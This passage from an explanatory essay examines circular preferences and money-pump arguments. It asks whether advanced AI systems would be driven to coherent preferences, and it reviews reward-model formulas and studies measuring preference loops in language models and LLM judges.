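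Defenders of transitivity distinguish between options in the same way. Davidson and colleagues answer the objection that people's preferences change with time by saying that an option today and the same option tomorrow can count as two different options.

Sometimes we can take away the experience and see whether the cycle remains. Suppose the traveller has a voucher for one holiday next June, and can switch it between Paris, Rome and Vienna for a small fee each time. If her preferences among the three holidays are circular, she can pay three fees in one afternoon and end up with the voucher she started with. She can't say that she paid for a week in Paris, because she hasn't travelled yet.

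She could still say that she wanted to exchange the vouchers, and if any description of an outcome is allowed, nobody can correct her. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, shows how to do this for any cycle. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, divide A into two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The agent can now rank everything without a cycle:

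A when the alternative is B > B > C > A when the alternative is C.

Maurice escaped his cycle this way in the first section, by distinguishing two ways of staying at home. But he had a reason to distinguish them, since he didn't want to be a coward. Filipović compares him with Herb, an investor who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative. His preferences look irrational, but if we can divide outcomes however we like, they are as consistent as Maurice's.

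An agent who can redescribe her options freely can also avoid the upfront pump. The customer can say that she generally prefers paying a cent for mushroom to having onion, but prefers onion to "paying a cent for mushroom when I could have kept it for nothing", so she turns down the first offer. But if every such description is allowed, no agent can violate transitivity, as the first section noted, and anyone who thinks that rationality is only a matter of consistency has no standard of rationality left.

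Broome proposes treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is reasonable to want to avoid cowardice, so Maurice's distinction is legitimate. Herb cares only about returns, and the return on a Fiat share doesn't depend on what else he could have bought, so buying Fiat counts as a single outcome for him. Gustafsson adopts a similar principle and argues that it is irrational to care whether one could have kept the mushroom for nothing. If he is right, the customer can't use that difference to escape.

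The proposal requires someone to decide which preferences are rational, and consistency was supposed to make that unnecessary. Filipović changes Maurice's story to show how hard this decision can be. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after turning down a trip to see them. If feeling silly is a good enough reason to divide an outcome into two, it is hard to see why Herb's hatred isn't. To know whether the feeling makes staying at home a worse outcome, we need to know whether Maurice may treat it as a different one, which is what we were trying to find out. Filipović suggests giving up on redescription and accepting that rationality requires transitivity only in some kinds of decisions.

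Broome's problem is about what an agent may reasonably care about. We can often find out more easily what the agent does care about, by offering it all the steps at once. The woman who flew to Paris would have bought a return ticket. We can ask the pizza customer whether she would pay a cent to have her order changed three times and get the same slice. If she says yes, she values the changes and has lost nothing. If she says no, she has agreed one step at a time to something she would have refused as a whole.

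### Bad preferences or a bad policy?

A customer who says no has a reason to change something, but the pump doesn't show what she should change. Yudkowsky points out that there are at least six consistent ways to rank three toppings, and any of them would keep her from paying to return to the slice she started with. She could also keep her preferences and change how she acts on them, for example by refusing to pay for any slice she has already given up. The pump shows that accepting every offer of something she prefers gives her a worse result than another available policy would. Even that is true only if she minds losing the cent, and a later section discusses whether she does.

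Gustafsson nevertheless thinks the customer's preferences are at fault. In the upfront pump, paying the cent is the best she can do at the first offer, given what she will do later. She can't get the free mushroom because her cyclic preferences would lead her to take the onion at the second offer. But this conclusion depends on his assumption that she ignores her earlier plans. If she can bind herself to refuse the onion and the pineapple, she keeps her cent without giving up her cyclic preferences.

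Rabinowicz, who invented the pump for agents with foresight, doesn't think it proves that circular preferences are irrational. He argues that we should judge attitudes by their grounds as well as by their consequences, and that reasonable attitudes can leave a person open to exploitation. Suppose a woman fears that someone will brainwash her into doubting a claim that she has good reason to believe. She thinks there is a one in five chance that she will come to give the claim a probability of only 1/2, and that in that case its true probability will be 3/4. A bookmaker sells her two bets that are fair by her present lights:

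- The first costs 1 and pays 5 if her confidence falls to 1/2.
- The second costs 15 and pays 20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if her confidence doesn't fall.

If her confidence doesn't fall, she loses the 1 she paid for the first bet. If it does, she makes 4 on the first bet, but she now values the second at only 10, and the bookmaker buys it back at that price, so she loses 5 on it. She loses 1 either way. If the bookmaker makes each bet slightly better for her and will offer to buy back the second whatever she does today, she loses even if she foresees all this. Yet it was reasonable of her to distrust her future opinion.

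Rabinowicz admits that the comparison is imperfect, because someone with circular preferences doesn't expect their judgment to get worse. His other comparison is closer. Suppose a married couple share their money, but each decides alone what to buy. The wife prefers pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion, and the husband prefers onion to pineapple. The seller charges the wife a cent to change mushroom to pineapple, then lets the husband change pineapple to onion and the wife change onion back to mushroom. The couple have made the same trades as the customer at the beginning and lost the same cent, although neither of them has circular preferences. They could prevent this, without changing their preferences, by agreeing to consult each other before changing an order.

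## Should intelligent machines be expected to have circular preferences?

The married couple lost a cent because a different person judged each trade. A single machine could make the same mistake if different considerations settled different comparisons. Byrnes expects this of "brain-like AGI", an artificial general intelligence (a machine about as capable as a person at most mental work) that learns and decides roughly as he thinks brains do. Those who disagree say cycles are wasteful, so the machine, its makers or its competitors will get rid of them.

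### One score for each thought

In Byrnes's account, the machine learns a model of the world, and a thought is whatever part of that model is active at the time, such as a plan or a memory. Learned predictors estimate several effects of the thought, such as whether it would satisfy the machine's curiosity. A simpler, fixed part of the machine combines the estimates into one score, perhaps with a weighted average. The machine uses high-scoring thoughts to guide its actions and drops low-scoring ones.

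If a machine gives every thought a single score, its preferences among thoughts can't be circular. But it can think of one outcome in several ways, as the prize winner did with her plates, and each way gets its own score. Suppose the machine is choosing how its owner will travel to a meeting, and each comparison brings different aspects of the options to mind. The scores in this example are made up.

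| Comparison | First thought | Second thought | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train or plane | Working on the train: 7 | Queueing at the airport: 5 | Train |
| Plane or coach | Landing before noon: 8 | Arriving by coach at night: 6 | Plane |
| Coach or train | A very cheap coach ticket: 9 | An expensive train ticket: 4 | Coach |

The six thoughts have a consistent ranking, from 9 down to 4, but the machine prefers the train to the plane, the plane to the coach, and the coach to the train. If it called up both thoughts about each journey and averaged them, the coach would score 7.5, the plane 6.5 and the train 5.5, and the cycle would disappear. Real outcomes have far too many aspects for a machine to do this every time.

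Byrnes says designers will try not to build machines with human weaknesses such as circular preferences, but he bets that some human errors come from the difficulty of getting information out of a large world model. There are only so many efficient ways to do this, so machines would make some of the same errors, and designers couldn't fix them in the source code. They would have to teach the machine to watch for its mistakes, much as people read books about clear thinking. He counts the halo effect, in which one good feature of a thing improves our view of everything else about it, among these errors. He thinks machines are less likely to share some other human failings, such as those that come from wanting approval.

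This is a guess about machines that nobody has built, and it doesn't establish how serious their cycles would be. That depends on how much the score for an outcome can vary. If each outcome's score always stayed within half a point of its central value, the central values in any cycle of three outcomes would be less than two points apart, so the machine would go in circles only among options it rated about equally.

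Greater intelligence might make consistency harder. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, cites the observation that many animals come closer than humans do to satisfying the standard conditions for rational preference. One possible reason is that humans draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences to keep consistent. Ten options contain 120 sets of three that could form a cycle, and a hundred contain 161,700. Bales doesn't consider this argument decisive, but it gives a reason to doubt that smarter machines must be more consistent.

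### The pressure towards coherence

The case against expecting circular preferences draws heavily on *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that self-improving systems will be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. A machine that can rewrite itself has to ensure that later versions still serve its present goals, and this is easier if it has stated those goals explicitly.

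Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, compared the pressure on self-examining machines to become more rational with similar pressures in markets and in nature. In a market, people who find a flaw in someone's preferences can take money from them. In nature, rival species can exploit a flaw in an animal's behaviour. Both pressures make agents more rational, but they act only on flaws that a competitor is already exploiting. A machine that examines its own structure can look for every flaw that anyone might exploit, and has a reason to remove each one if doing so doesn't take too many resources.

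Grace distinguishes three ways a machine could come under pressure to be coherent. It may reform itself, the people or selection processes that produce it may favour coherence, or coherent machines may outcompete it. Arguments for coherence do not make a machine coherent by themselves. In the first two cases, the machine or its makers must notice the inconsistency, care about it and be able to correct it.

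She gives the example of a bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 weekly discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the first one. The bot wants its user to have a gym membership, a better membership, and more money, but it weighs these aims differently in different comparisons. If it would also choose the $5 membership over the evening one, its preferences form a cycle. The bot has a reason to change because it cares about its user's money, and its user and makers have similar reasons to change it.

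### Would the machine reform itself?

Grace assumes for the sake of argument that an incoherent agent has reason to reform, but she isn't sure it does by its own standards. Bales describes a case that shows the difficulty. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is building a successor that will rank A above B and B above C. The successor would pay to get A instead of C. The first machine prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor would be paying to make things worse. Any other consistent ranking would have the same problem, because it must drop at least one of the original preferences.

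Bales's argument assumes that the machine cares about what happens, not about which machine causes it. It also covers only one of the downsides the machine has to weigh. Keeping the cycle could have a larger one if the machine often encounters all three options. A later section discusses how such a machine might decide.

The machine would also have to find its cycles, which is harder than Omohundro suggests when he describes a system inspecting its own structure. In the travel example, no single choice looks wrong. The machine would notice the problem only if it remembered all three comparisons and considered them together.

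### Would designers remove the cycles?

Bales is unsure that machines will modify themselves to avoid exploitation, so he concentrates on the second route. Developers will work hard to make their systems capable, keep the ones that perform best, and use AI to improve the next generation. If circular preferences make a system less capable, this work should reduce them. Bales accepts this but doubts that the work would remove them completely.

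Bales points out that companies face strong pressure to make good decisions, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Three directors can produce a cycle even if each has consistent rankings, just as the flat hunter's three aspects can. Since boards still vote, either their cycles do little harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm. This is weak evidence, as Bales acknowledges, because boards that could vote in circles may seldom do so.

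His main argument is that developers might do more good by teaching a machine about financial markets than by removing the last few cycles in its preferences. To use a money pump, an adversary would have to know the machine's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the goods to trade. An adversary who met all these conditions might find it easier to lie to the machine or threaten it, and consistent preferences would not prevent either.

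Limited computing power is another reason to doubt that machines will have perfectly consistent preferences. Thirty yes-or-no features are enough to describe over a billion possible states of the world. A machine that made perfectly consistent decisions over very detailed descriptions would need an impossible amount of computing power, though it could manage with coarser ones. This objection is stronger against the full theory of rational choice than against transitivity alone. For example, a machine that always buys the cheapest ticket has a transitive ranking and needs almost no computation. A ranking that is both consistent and sensitive to everything the machine cares about requires much more.

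However, Bales notes that a machine may be easier to exploit than a person if an adversary gets hold of its source code. An agent can also waste resources on a cycle without any adversary, as in the example of the visitor to the park.

Bales ends with the weaker prediction that AI will come closer to coherence than it otherwise would, especially in situations that it is likely to face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Such a machine might appear consistent to the people who deal with it and still have circular preferences among options that nobody offers it. This seems more reasonable than predicting either a perfectly coherent machine or one that anyone could use as a money pump.

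### Does competition favour transitive choices?

Grace observes that people are still incoherent after the third route has had hundreds of thousands of years to act on them, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. But she warns against applying this directly to machines, since computers have quickly learned to do things that took humans a very long time. Humans may also have faced pressures toward incoherence. For instance, hypocrisy can benefit social animals.

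Competition can even favour circular choices. Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, describes a model by the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in which an animal trying to survive the winter chooses where to forage. The food is equally nutritious everywhere, but the places differ in the risk from predators and the chance of finding food. When the animal's energy reserves are intermediate, the strategy that maximises its fitness involves intransitive choices.

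A two-day example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen. An animal has enough reserves to survive one day without food. Each day it must choose between the same two places to go.

| Place | Risk of being eaten | Chance of finding food if not eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 0% | 15% |
| Meadow | 30% | 60% |
| Shore | 32% | 90% |

If the animal finds food on the first day, it can go to the safer place on the second. If it doesn't, it must find food on the second day, so it goes wherever it has the better chance of both eating and surviving. That chance is 15 percent at the hedge, 42 percent in the meadow and about 61 percent on the shore. When the choice is between the hedge and the meadow, an animal that starts at the hedge survives both days with probability 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × 0.42 = 0.507. The other figures are calculated in the same way.

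| Places available | Chance of surviving both days, by first day's choice | Better first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge and meadow | Hedge 50.7%, meadow 53.8% | Meadow |
| Meadow and shore | Meadow 46.5%, shore 47.0% | Shore |
| Shore and hedge | Shore 65.4%, hedge 67.0% | Hedge |

The animal does best to start in the meadow rather than the hedge, the shore rather than the meadow, and the hedge rather than the shore. Starting in the hedge is good only if the animal can go to the shore the next day when it is hungry. A well-fed animal would always choose the safer place, and a starving one would always choose the place with the better chance of food, so neither would make circular choices.

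Strictly speaking, this animal's preferences aren't circular. A day at the hedge leads to a different future when the shore is the alternative, so the animal, like Maurice, faces two different versions of the same option. It ranks those futures consistently by its chance of survival. The philosopher Samir Okasha, whose reading Veit follows, concludes that we should judge the whole strategy and not each choice separately. So competition pushes machines to avoid waste, but a successful machine may still choose in a circle when its choices affect one another.

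### Do any theorems rule out cycles?

Yudkowsky goes further than Omohundro, who appeals to incentives. He thinks a family of theorems all point to the conclusion that an agent is using a dominated strategy unless we can describe it as maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the utilities of all possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Thornley (2023) replies in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems people cite supports this conclusion.

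The best known of these theorems is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. Two of them are completeness and transitivity. The third, independence, requires that an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the two gambles are otherwise identical. The fourth, continuity, rules out outcomes so good or bad that no change in probability could make up for them. The theorem has nothing to do with losing money. Another result, the complete class theorem, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show what happens to an agent that lacks them.

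Philosophers need a separate money-pump argument for each condition on preferences. Bales finds none for continuity. The closest argument shows only that some agents would pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which is not a guaranteed loss. This gap doesn't affect the argument against circular preferences.

Thornley mainly attacks the argument for completeness. The woman who can't rank her job offers might give up the improved Lisbon offer for Oslo, and then Oslo for the original Lisbon offer, losing 100 euros a year. But she can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the improved Lisbon offer, she would refuse the original one and keep Oslo. Thornley proves that an agent that can foresee its trades can follow this policy without ever acting against its preferences.

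The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, so it doesn't cover an agent with cyclic preferences. If the pizza customer facing the upfront pump refuses to pay the cent, Thornley's policy stops her from taking the onion at the second offer, because she has turned down the mushroom minus a cent, which she prefers to onion. At the third offer, it stops her from taking the pineapple, because she has turned down the onion, which she prefers to pineapple. She ends up with the mushroom for free, but only by refusing pineapple, which she prefers to mushroom.

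In the discussion under Thornley's essay, a reader offered a short theorem that does apply to cycles. Let *p*(X, Y) be the amount an agent would pay to swap X for Y, with a negative number if someone would have to pay the agent. Suppose that no series of swaps that returns the agent to its starting point costs it money overall. Then

if *p*(A, B) > 0 and *p*(B, C) > 0, it follows that *p*(C, A) < 0.

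An agent with circular preferences among three options would pay for the first two swaps around the cycle and make the third without being paid, so it would lose money overall. Thornley accepts the proof, but says that it rules out only cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility.

The theorem assumes that the agent has a fixed price for every swap and that nobody can pump it for money. Bales doubts that the second assumption holds for advanced machines. Thornley's criticism therefore leaves the case against cycles largely unchanged. A machine with a cycle could lose money, but whether we should expect machines without cycles still depends on the incentives.

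### What training does

Developers of language models already train them on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second system, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer people will prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each answer one score *r*:

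*P*(A over B) = *σ*(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where *σ*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*t*)).

Since the scores are ordinary numbers, they can't represent a cycle. Suppose people choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 70 percent of the time. Majority preferences can form a cycle even if every person has a consistent ranking, as Condorcet showed for voters. To predict the first two results, the model has to score A about 0.85 above B, and B about 0.85 above C. It then predicts that people will choose A over C 84 percent of the time, but they do so only 30 percent of the time. If the data contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, the model fits them best by giving the answers equal scores, which predicts 50 percent for each pair.

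Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, discuss an alternative called the General Preference Model. It gives each answer a list of numbers, or vector, *v*, and calculates

*P*(A over B) = *σ*(*s*(A, B)), where *s*(A, B) = *v*(A)ᵀ*W v*(B).

The matrix *W* satisfies *W*ᵀ = −*W*, which ensures that *s*(B, A) = −*s*(A, B). If each vector has two numbers, *x* and *y*, the simplest such matrix gives

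*s*(A, B) = *x*(A)*y*(B) − *y*(A)*x*(B).

If the three answers are evenly spaced around a circle, with A at (1, 0), B at (−0.5, 0.87) and C at (−0.5, −0.87), then *s*(A, B), *s*(B, C) and *s*(C, A) all equal about 0.87, and the model correctly predicts the 70 percent cycle.

But this model has trouble with an answer that is better than everything in a cycle. Suppose people prefer a fourth answer, D, to A, B and C. The vectors of A, B and C add up to zero, so wherever we place D, its three values of *s* also add up to zero, and it can't beat all three. Longer vectors would make room for D, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length there is some cycle that leaves no room. They therefore add the two models together:

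*s*(A, B) = *r*(A) − *r*(B) + *v*(A)ᵀ*W v*(B).

If D has a reward of 2 and the others have 0, D beats each of them at least 73 percent of the time, and the cycle among A, B and C remains. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the combined model outperformed both of the others, by 1.23 percent in one example. Huang and colleagues emphasise the combined model's results on ties, so the improvement is only weak evidence that cycles are common in human feedback.

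Training on cyclic preferences needn't make a language model choose in a circle. Some training methods look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time.

A transitive reward model does not guarantee transitive choices either, because in practice the score depends on the prompt as well as the answer. "Train or plane?" and "Coach or train?" are different prompts, and the answer "train" can have a different score in each. If the six numbers in the travel example were rewards, a language model that always gave the highest-reward answer would choose the train over the plane, the plane over the coach, and the coach over the train, although the reward model has no cycle within any one prompt.

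A trained model won't maximise the reward exactly. Developers usually penalise it for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, so it can keep inconsistencies it learned from human writing. Byrnes says that a brain-like machine would judge plans by what it had learned to value, which need not match the rewards it would get. Even if developers removed every cycle from the rewards, some could remain in the machine's evaluations.

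## Do today's language models choose in circles?

Language models sometimes choose in circles. The more capable ones rarely do this when the options are very different, but loops become more common when the options are similar. Researchers measure this by offering a model two options at a time and counting the loops among its choices.

### Counting loops

In a typical experiment, the researcher describes two states of the world, labels them A and B, and tells the model to reply with one letter. She does this for many pairs, and asks about each pair more than once because language models choose their words partly at random and may change their answers. She then takes the options three at a time and checks whether the choices form a loop.

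As noted earlier, coin flips make a quarter of all triples cyclic, since two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are loops.

A quarter is also close to the highest possible rate for a long list of options. In a triple without a loop, exactly one option beats the other two, and an option that beats *w* others is the winner in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triples. Fifty options form 19,600 triples. Loops are most common if every option wins 24 or 25 of its 49 comparisons. In that case 14,400 triples have a winner and the other 5,200, or 27 percent, are loops. So a model with loops in 20 percent of its triples isn't far from choosing at random, even though the other 80 percent are consistent.

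Many models also favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. A model that ignores the content and always picks the first option will look consistent if the researcher shows it x before y, y before z, and x before z. If she shows it z before x in the last comparison, its choices form a loop. If she asks every question in both orders and combines the answers, she finds that the model picks each option half the time and has no preference.

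### Parrots and portfolios

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 18 open-source and five proprietary models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers. They then sampled triples of outcomes at random and computed the probability that the preferences formed a loop. This probability fell sharply as the models became more capable, and was below 1 percent for the largest ones.

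Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single noisy scale could explain each model's choices. They assumed that the value of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution with mean *μ*(x) and variance *σ*²(x), independently of the other outcomes. The probability of choosing x over y is then

*P*(x over y) = Φ((*μ*(x) − *μ*(y)) / √(*σ*²(x) + *σ*²(y))),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *t*. The model usually chooses whichever outcome has the higher mean, so the fitted scale rules out cycles among its majority choices. It predicted new choices more accurately for larger models.

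These results are compatible with cycles among similar outcomes. Five hundred outcomes form more than 20 million triples, and most of them contain outcomes that are easy to rank. Suppose a model sorted the outcomes into ten groups of 50, always preferred an outcome from a better group, and decided each pair within a group by a coin toss. Only triples from a single group, about 1 percent of the total, could form cycles. A quarter of those would do so, or 0.24 percent of all triples. The model would look extremely consistent even though it had no stable preference between any two outcomes in the same group.

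Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied a narrower choice. They gave 12 models pairs of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. For example, one portfolio might have an expected return of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and the other 12 percent with a standard deviation of 20 percent. The model had to answer with a single letter for the portfolio it preferred, without reasoning first.

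For the seven open-weight models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect, Buchanan and Foster read the scores each model gave the letters A and B to separate its preference between the portfolios from its position bias. Suppose A scores 3 points more than B, and still scores 1 point more after the portfolios trade places. Half the difference between these gaps, 1 point, is the preference for the portfolio first labelled A. The other 2 points of the original gap are a preference for the label or position.

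After this correction, 11 of the 12 models had transitivity scores between 0.957 and 1.000, where 1 means no failures. Four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, scored 1.000. Buchanan and Foster's table of results lists 0.857 for the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, although their text says all the models scored between 0.957 and 1.000.

These scores have a different baseline, 0.5 for a model choosing at random. Buchanan and Foster scored a triple only if the first two choices formed a chain, such as x over y and y over z, so a coin flip between x and z would complete a loop half the time. Even Claude 4.5 Haiku did far better than chance.

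The task may also have been an easy one in which to be consistent. Portfolios differ in only two respects, and a simple formula described the models' choices quite well:

*V* = *μ* − *βR*, where *R* = *σ*² + *μ*².

Here *μ* is the expected return, *σ* is the standard deviation, and *β* measures the model's risk aversion. An agent that applies one formula with a fixed *β* to every pair can't choose in a circle, just as the prize winner couldn't when she used fixed weights for the number and beauty of her plates.

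### Judging other models' answers

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested two such judges, GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). They took three models' answers to the same instruction and had each judge compare every pair twice in each order, then averaged the results.

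GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive for about 4 percent of instructions when the three models it was judging differed clearly in ability, and for 8.45 percent when all three were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was between 21 and 23 percent in both cases, close to the rate for coin flips.

Position bias explains much of this. For more than 96 percent of instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three verdicts. But GPT-4-Turbo produced some non-transitive verdicts even on instructions where swapping never changed its verdicts. Xu and colleagues suggest that when answers are close in quality, the judge's criteria may lead it to prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

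The loops disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions. Among 20 models, they found no three in which each beat the next overall and the last beat the first. Combining judgments can also create cycles, as it does with Condorcet's voters, who each have a consistent ranking. The number of cycles a researcher finds therefore depends heavily on whether they count before or after averaging.

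Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, found a similar range of results with newer judges. When comparing answers to questions that need a long explanation, GPT-4o violated transitivity in 4.7 percent of cases, Llama-4-Scout in 12.2 percent and Gemini-2.5-flash in 15.3 percent. They left out triples in which one answer won both of the first two comparisons, because the third comparison can't complete a loop. A coin-flipping judge would therefore violate transitivity in more than a quarter of the remaining triples.

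The comparisons were hard, and each of the three judges agreed with the human preference only 68 or 69 percent of the time. The order of the answers may have mattered too, since swapping them lowered the accuracy of Gemini-2.5-flash and Llama-4-Scout by nearly two percentage points but barely changed GPT-4o's. Those two judges also had more violations than GPT-4o, though three models are too few to establish a pattern.

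### One ordering or several?

These studies treat a model as having one ranking that it applies imperfectly. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may have several rankings, each consistent, and use different ones on different occasions. Its choices could then form a loop when a researcher combines them, as happened with Jim's adviser and her three buildings.

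They tested seven open-weight models on four tasks, each with 50 items:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice
- which of two US cities has more inhabitants
- which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life

Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, with four versions of the prompt, both orders of the options, and several samples of each. The researchers labelled the options with random letters in case a model favoured the letter A or B.

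They first tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. It requires that if a model usually chooses x over y and y over z, it chooses x over z at least as often as in the more lopsided of those two pairs:

if *P*(xy) ≥ 1/2 and *P*(yz) ≥ 1/2, then *P*(xz) ≥ max(*P*(xy), *P*(yz)).

A model with one ranking and the same kind of independent noise on every item will satisfy this condition. On its scale, the gap between x and z is at least as large as the gap between x and y or between y and z, so noise is no more likely to reverse the choice between x and z than either of the other two choices.

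A model can violate this condition without having a cycle. Suppose it chooses x over y 90 percent of the time, y over z 80 percent, and x over z 70 percent. The last figure should be at least 90 percent, so it is 20 points too low. But the model's usual choices still rank x first, y second and z third. For a majority cycle, it would have to choose z over x more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues averaged these shortfalls over all triples and compared the result with 1,000 simulated data sets in which the chance that one item beat another depended only on the gap between their overall win rates. The real shortfalls were significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. They were also larger than expected when the researchers looked at one prompt and one order at a time, so position bias and differences in wording can't fully explain them. The typical excess ranged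 from almost nothing for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 on the runaway car.

Some triples were real majority cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent noise can explain the choices. This holds only if the noise is equally large for every item, which Mazeika and colleagues didn't assume. Suppose x has a mean value of 2, y has 1 and z has 0, but x is vaguely worded, so its value has a standard deviation of 3 while the others have 0.5. The formula for the noisy scale then gives

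*P*(xy) = 0.63, *P*(yz) = 0.92 and *P*(xz) = 0.74.

This violates strong stochastic transitivity, since 0.74 is less than 0.92, even though the model has a single ranking. Such violations alone therefore don't refute Mazeika and colleagues' account, but majority cycles like GPT-OSS's count against it if they are too strong to be sampling error.

### The mixture model

To look for several orderings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five. For each comparison, the language model is assumed to draw ordering *k* with probability *π*ₖ. It then tosses a coin with probability *α*ₖ, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores *θ*ₖ for that ordering. Within ordering *k*, the probability of choosing item *i* over item *j* is

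*P*ₖ(*i* over *j*) = *α*ₖ/2 + (1 − *α*ₖ) *σ*(*θ*ₖ(*i*) − *θ*ₖ(*j*)).

The coin toss allows for hard questions on which models say that they are picking at random.

The researchers summarised each mixture by its effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ *π*ₖ log *π*ₖ), where *π*ₖ is the weight of ordering *k*. This equals 1 if one ordering has all the weight and 2 if two orderings have equal weight. For comparison, they fitted the same mixture to human answers to the runaway-car question. The three human orderings had weights of 59, 26 and 15 percent, giving an effective number of 2.57. The first mostly favoured sparing children and pregnant women, and the second favoured sparing high-status people such as doctors and executives.

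| Model | Runaway car | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

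*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

In nine of the 28 cases, one ordering was enough or very nearly enough. In most of the others, the mixture seems to reflect a real pattern in the model's choices. Chawla and colleagues repeatedly hid a fifth of the pairs and predicted which option the model chose in each. The mixture usually predicted these choices at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car.

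The exact counts are less reliable. In tests on artificial data, the procedure recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five, and several models came close to the limit of five.

The number of orderings also doesn't correspond to the size of the violations. OLMo 3 needed only one ordering for half-lives, but with prompt and order held fixed, its typical excess shortfall was 7.7 percentage points. GPT-OSS needed nearly four for the runaway car, with an excess of 2.6 points. Something other than multiple orderings must cause OLMo's violations. It could be noise that differs between items, as in the example above, or noise that affects similar items together. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish the second kind from multiple orderings.

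Two of the four tasks have correct answers, so loops in them show confused beliefs rather than circular preferences. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but DeepSeek-R1 put it third in two of its orderings, which had a combined weight of 41 percent, and 41st in its main one. Learning Denver's population would fix this error, but no similar fact would determine whom the car should sacrifice.

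Chawla and colleagues describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts", but in their formula a single member, chosen at random, decides each comparison. A model that works this way has a consistent ranking at every moment. If the members took a majority vote instead, the model could have a circular preference, like the flat hunter who counts aspects.

Choice data can sometimes distinguish a mixture of consistent rankings from voting. A mixture must pass the test that Regenwetter and colleagues proposed for people, so it can't produce a loop of three items with more than a two-thirds majority at every step. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that a majority vote among three noisy scales, by contrast, can reproduce any choice probabilities among three items. A loop with 80 percent majorities at every step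 would therefore rule out a mixture, but a voting model's fit to a single triple would be no evidence for voting, because the model can fit any triple.

### Why the results differ

How often a model chooses in circles depends heavily on the type of option. GPT-4o had no transitivity failures with portfolios but failed 4.7 percent of the time when it judged long answers. A portfolio has two numbers to weigh, while answers can differ in completeness, clarity, length and accuracy, so a judge has many more opportunities to shift its attention between comparisons.

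More capable models also tend to choose more consistently, but the pattern is less regular than Mazeika and colleagues' trend suggests. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent than GPT-3.5-Turbo. With portfolios, however, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored higher (0.994) than the newer Gemma 4 with 31 billion (0.968). None of these studies includes the strongest models of autumn 2026, which may have even fewer loops.

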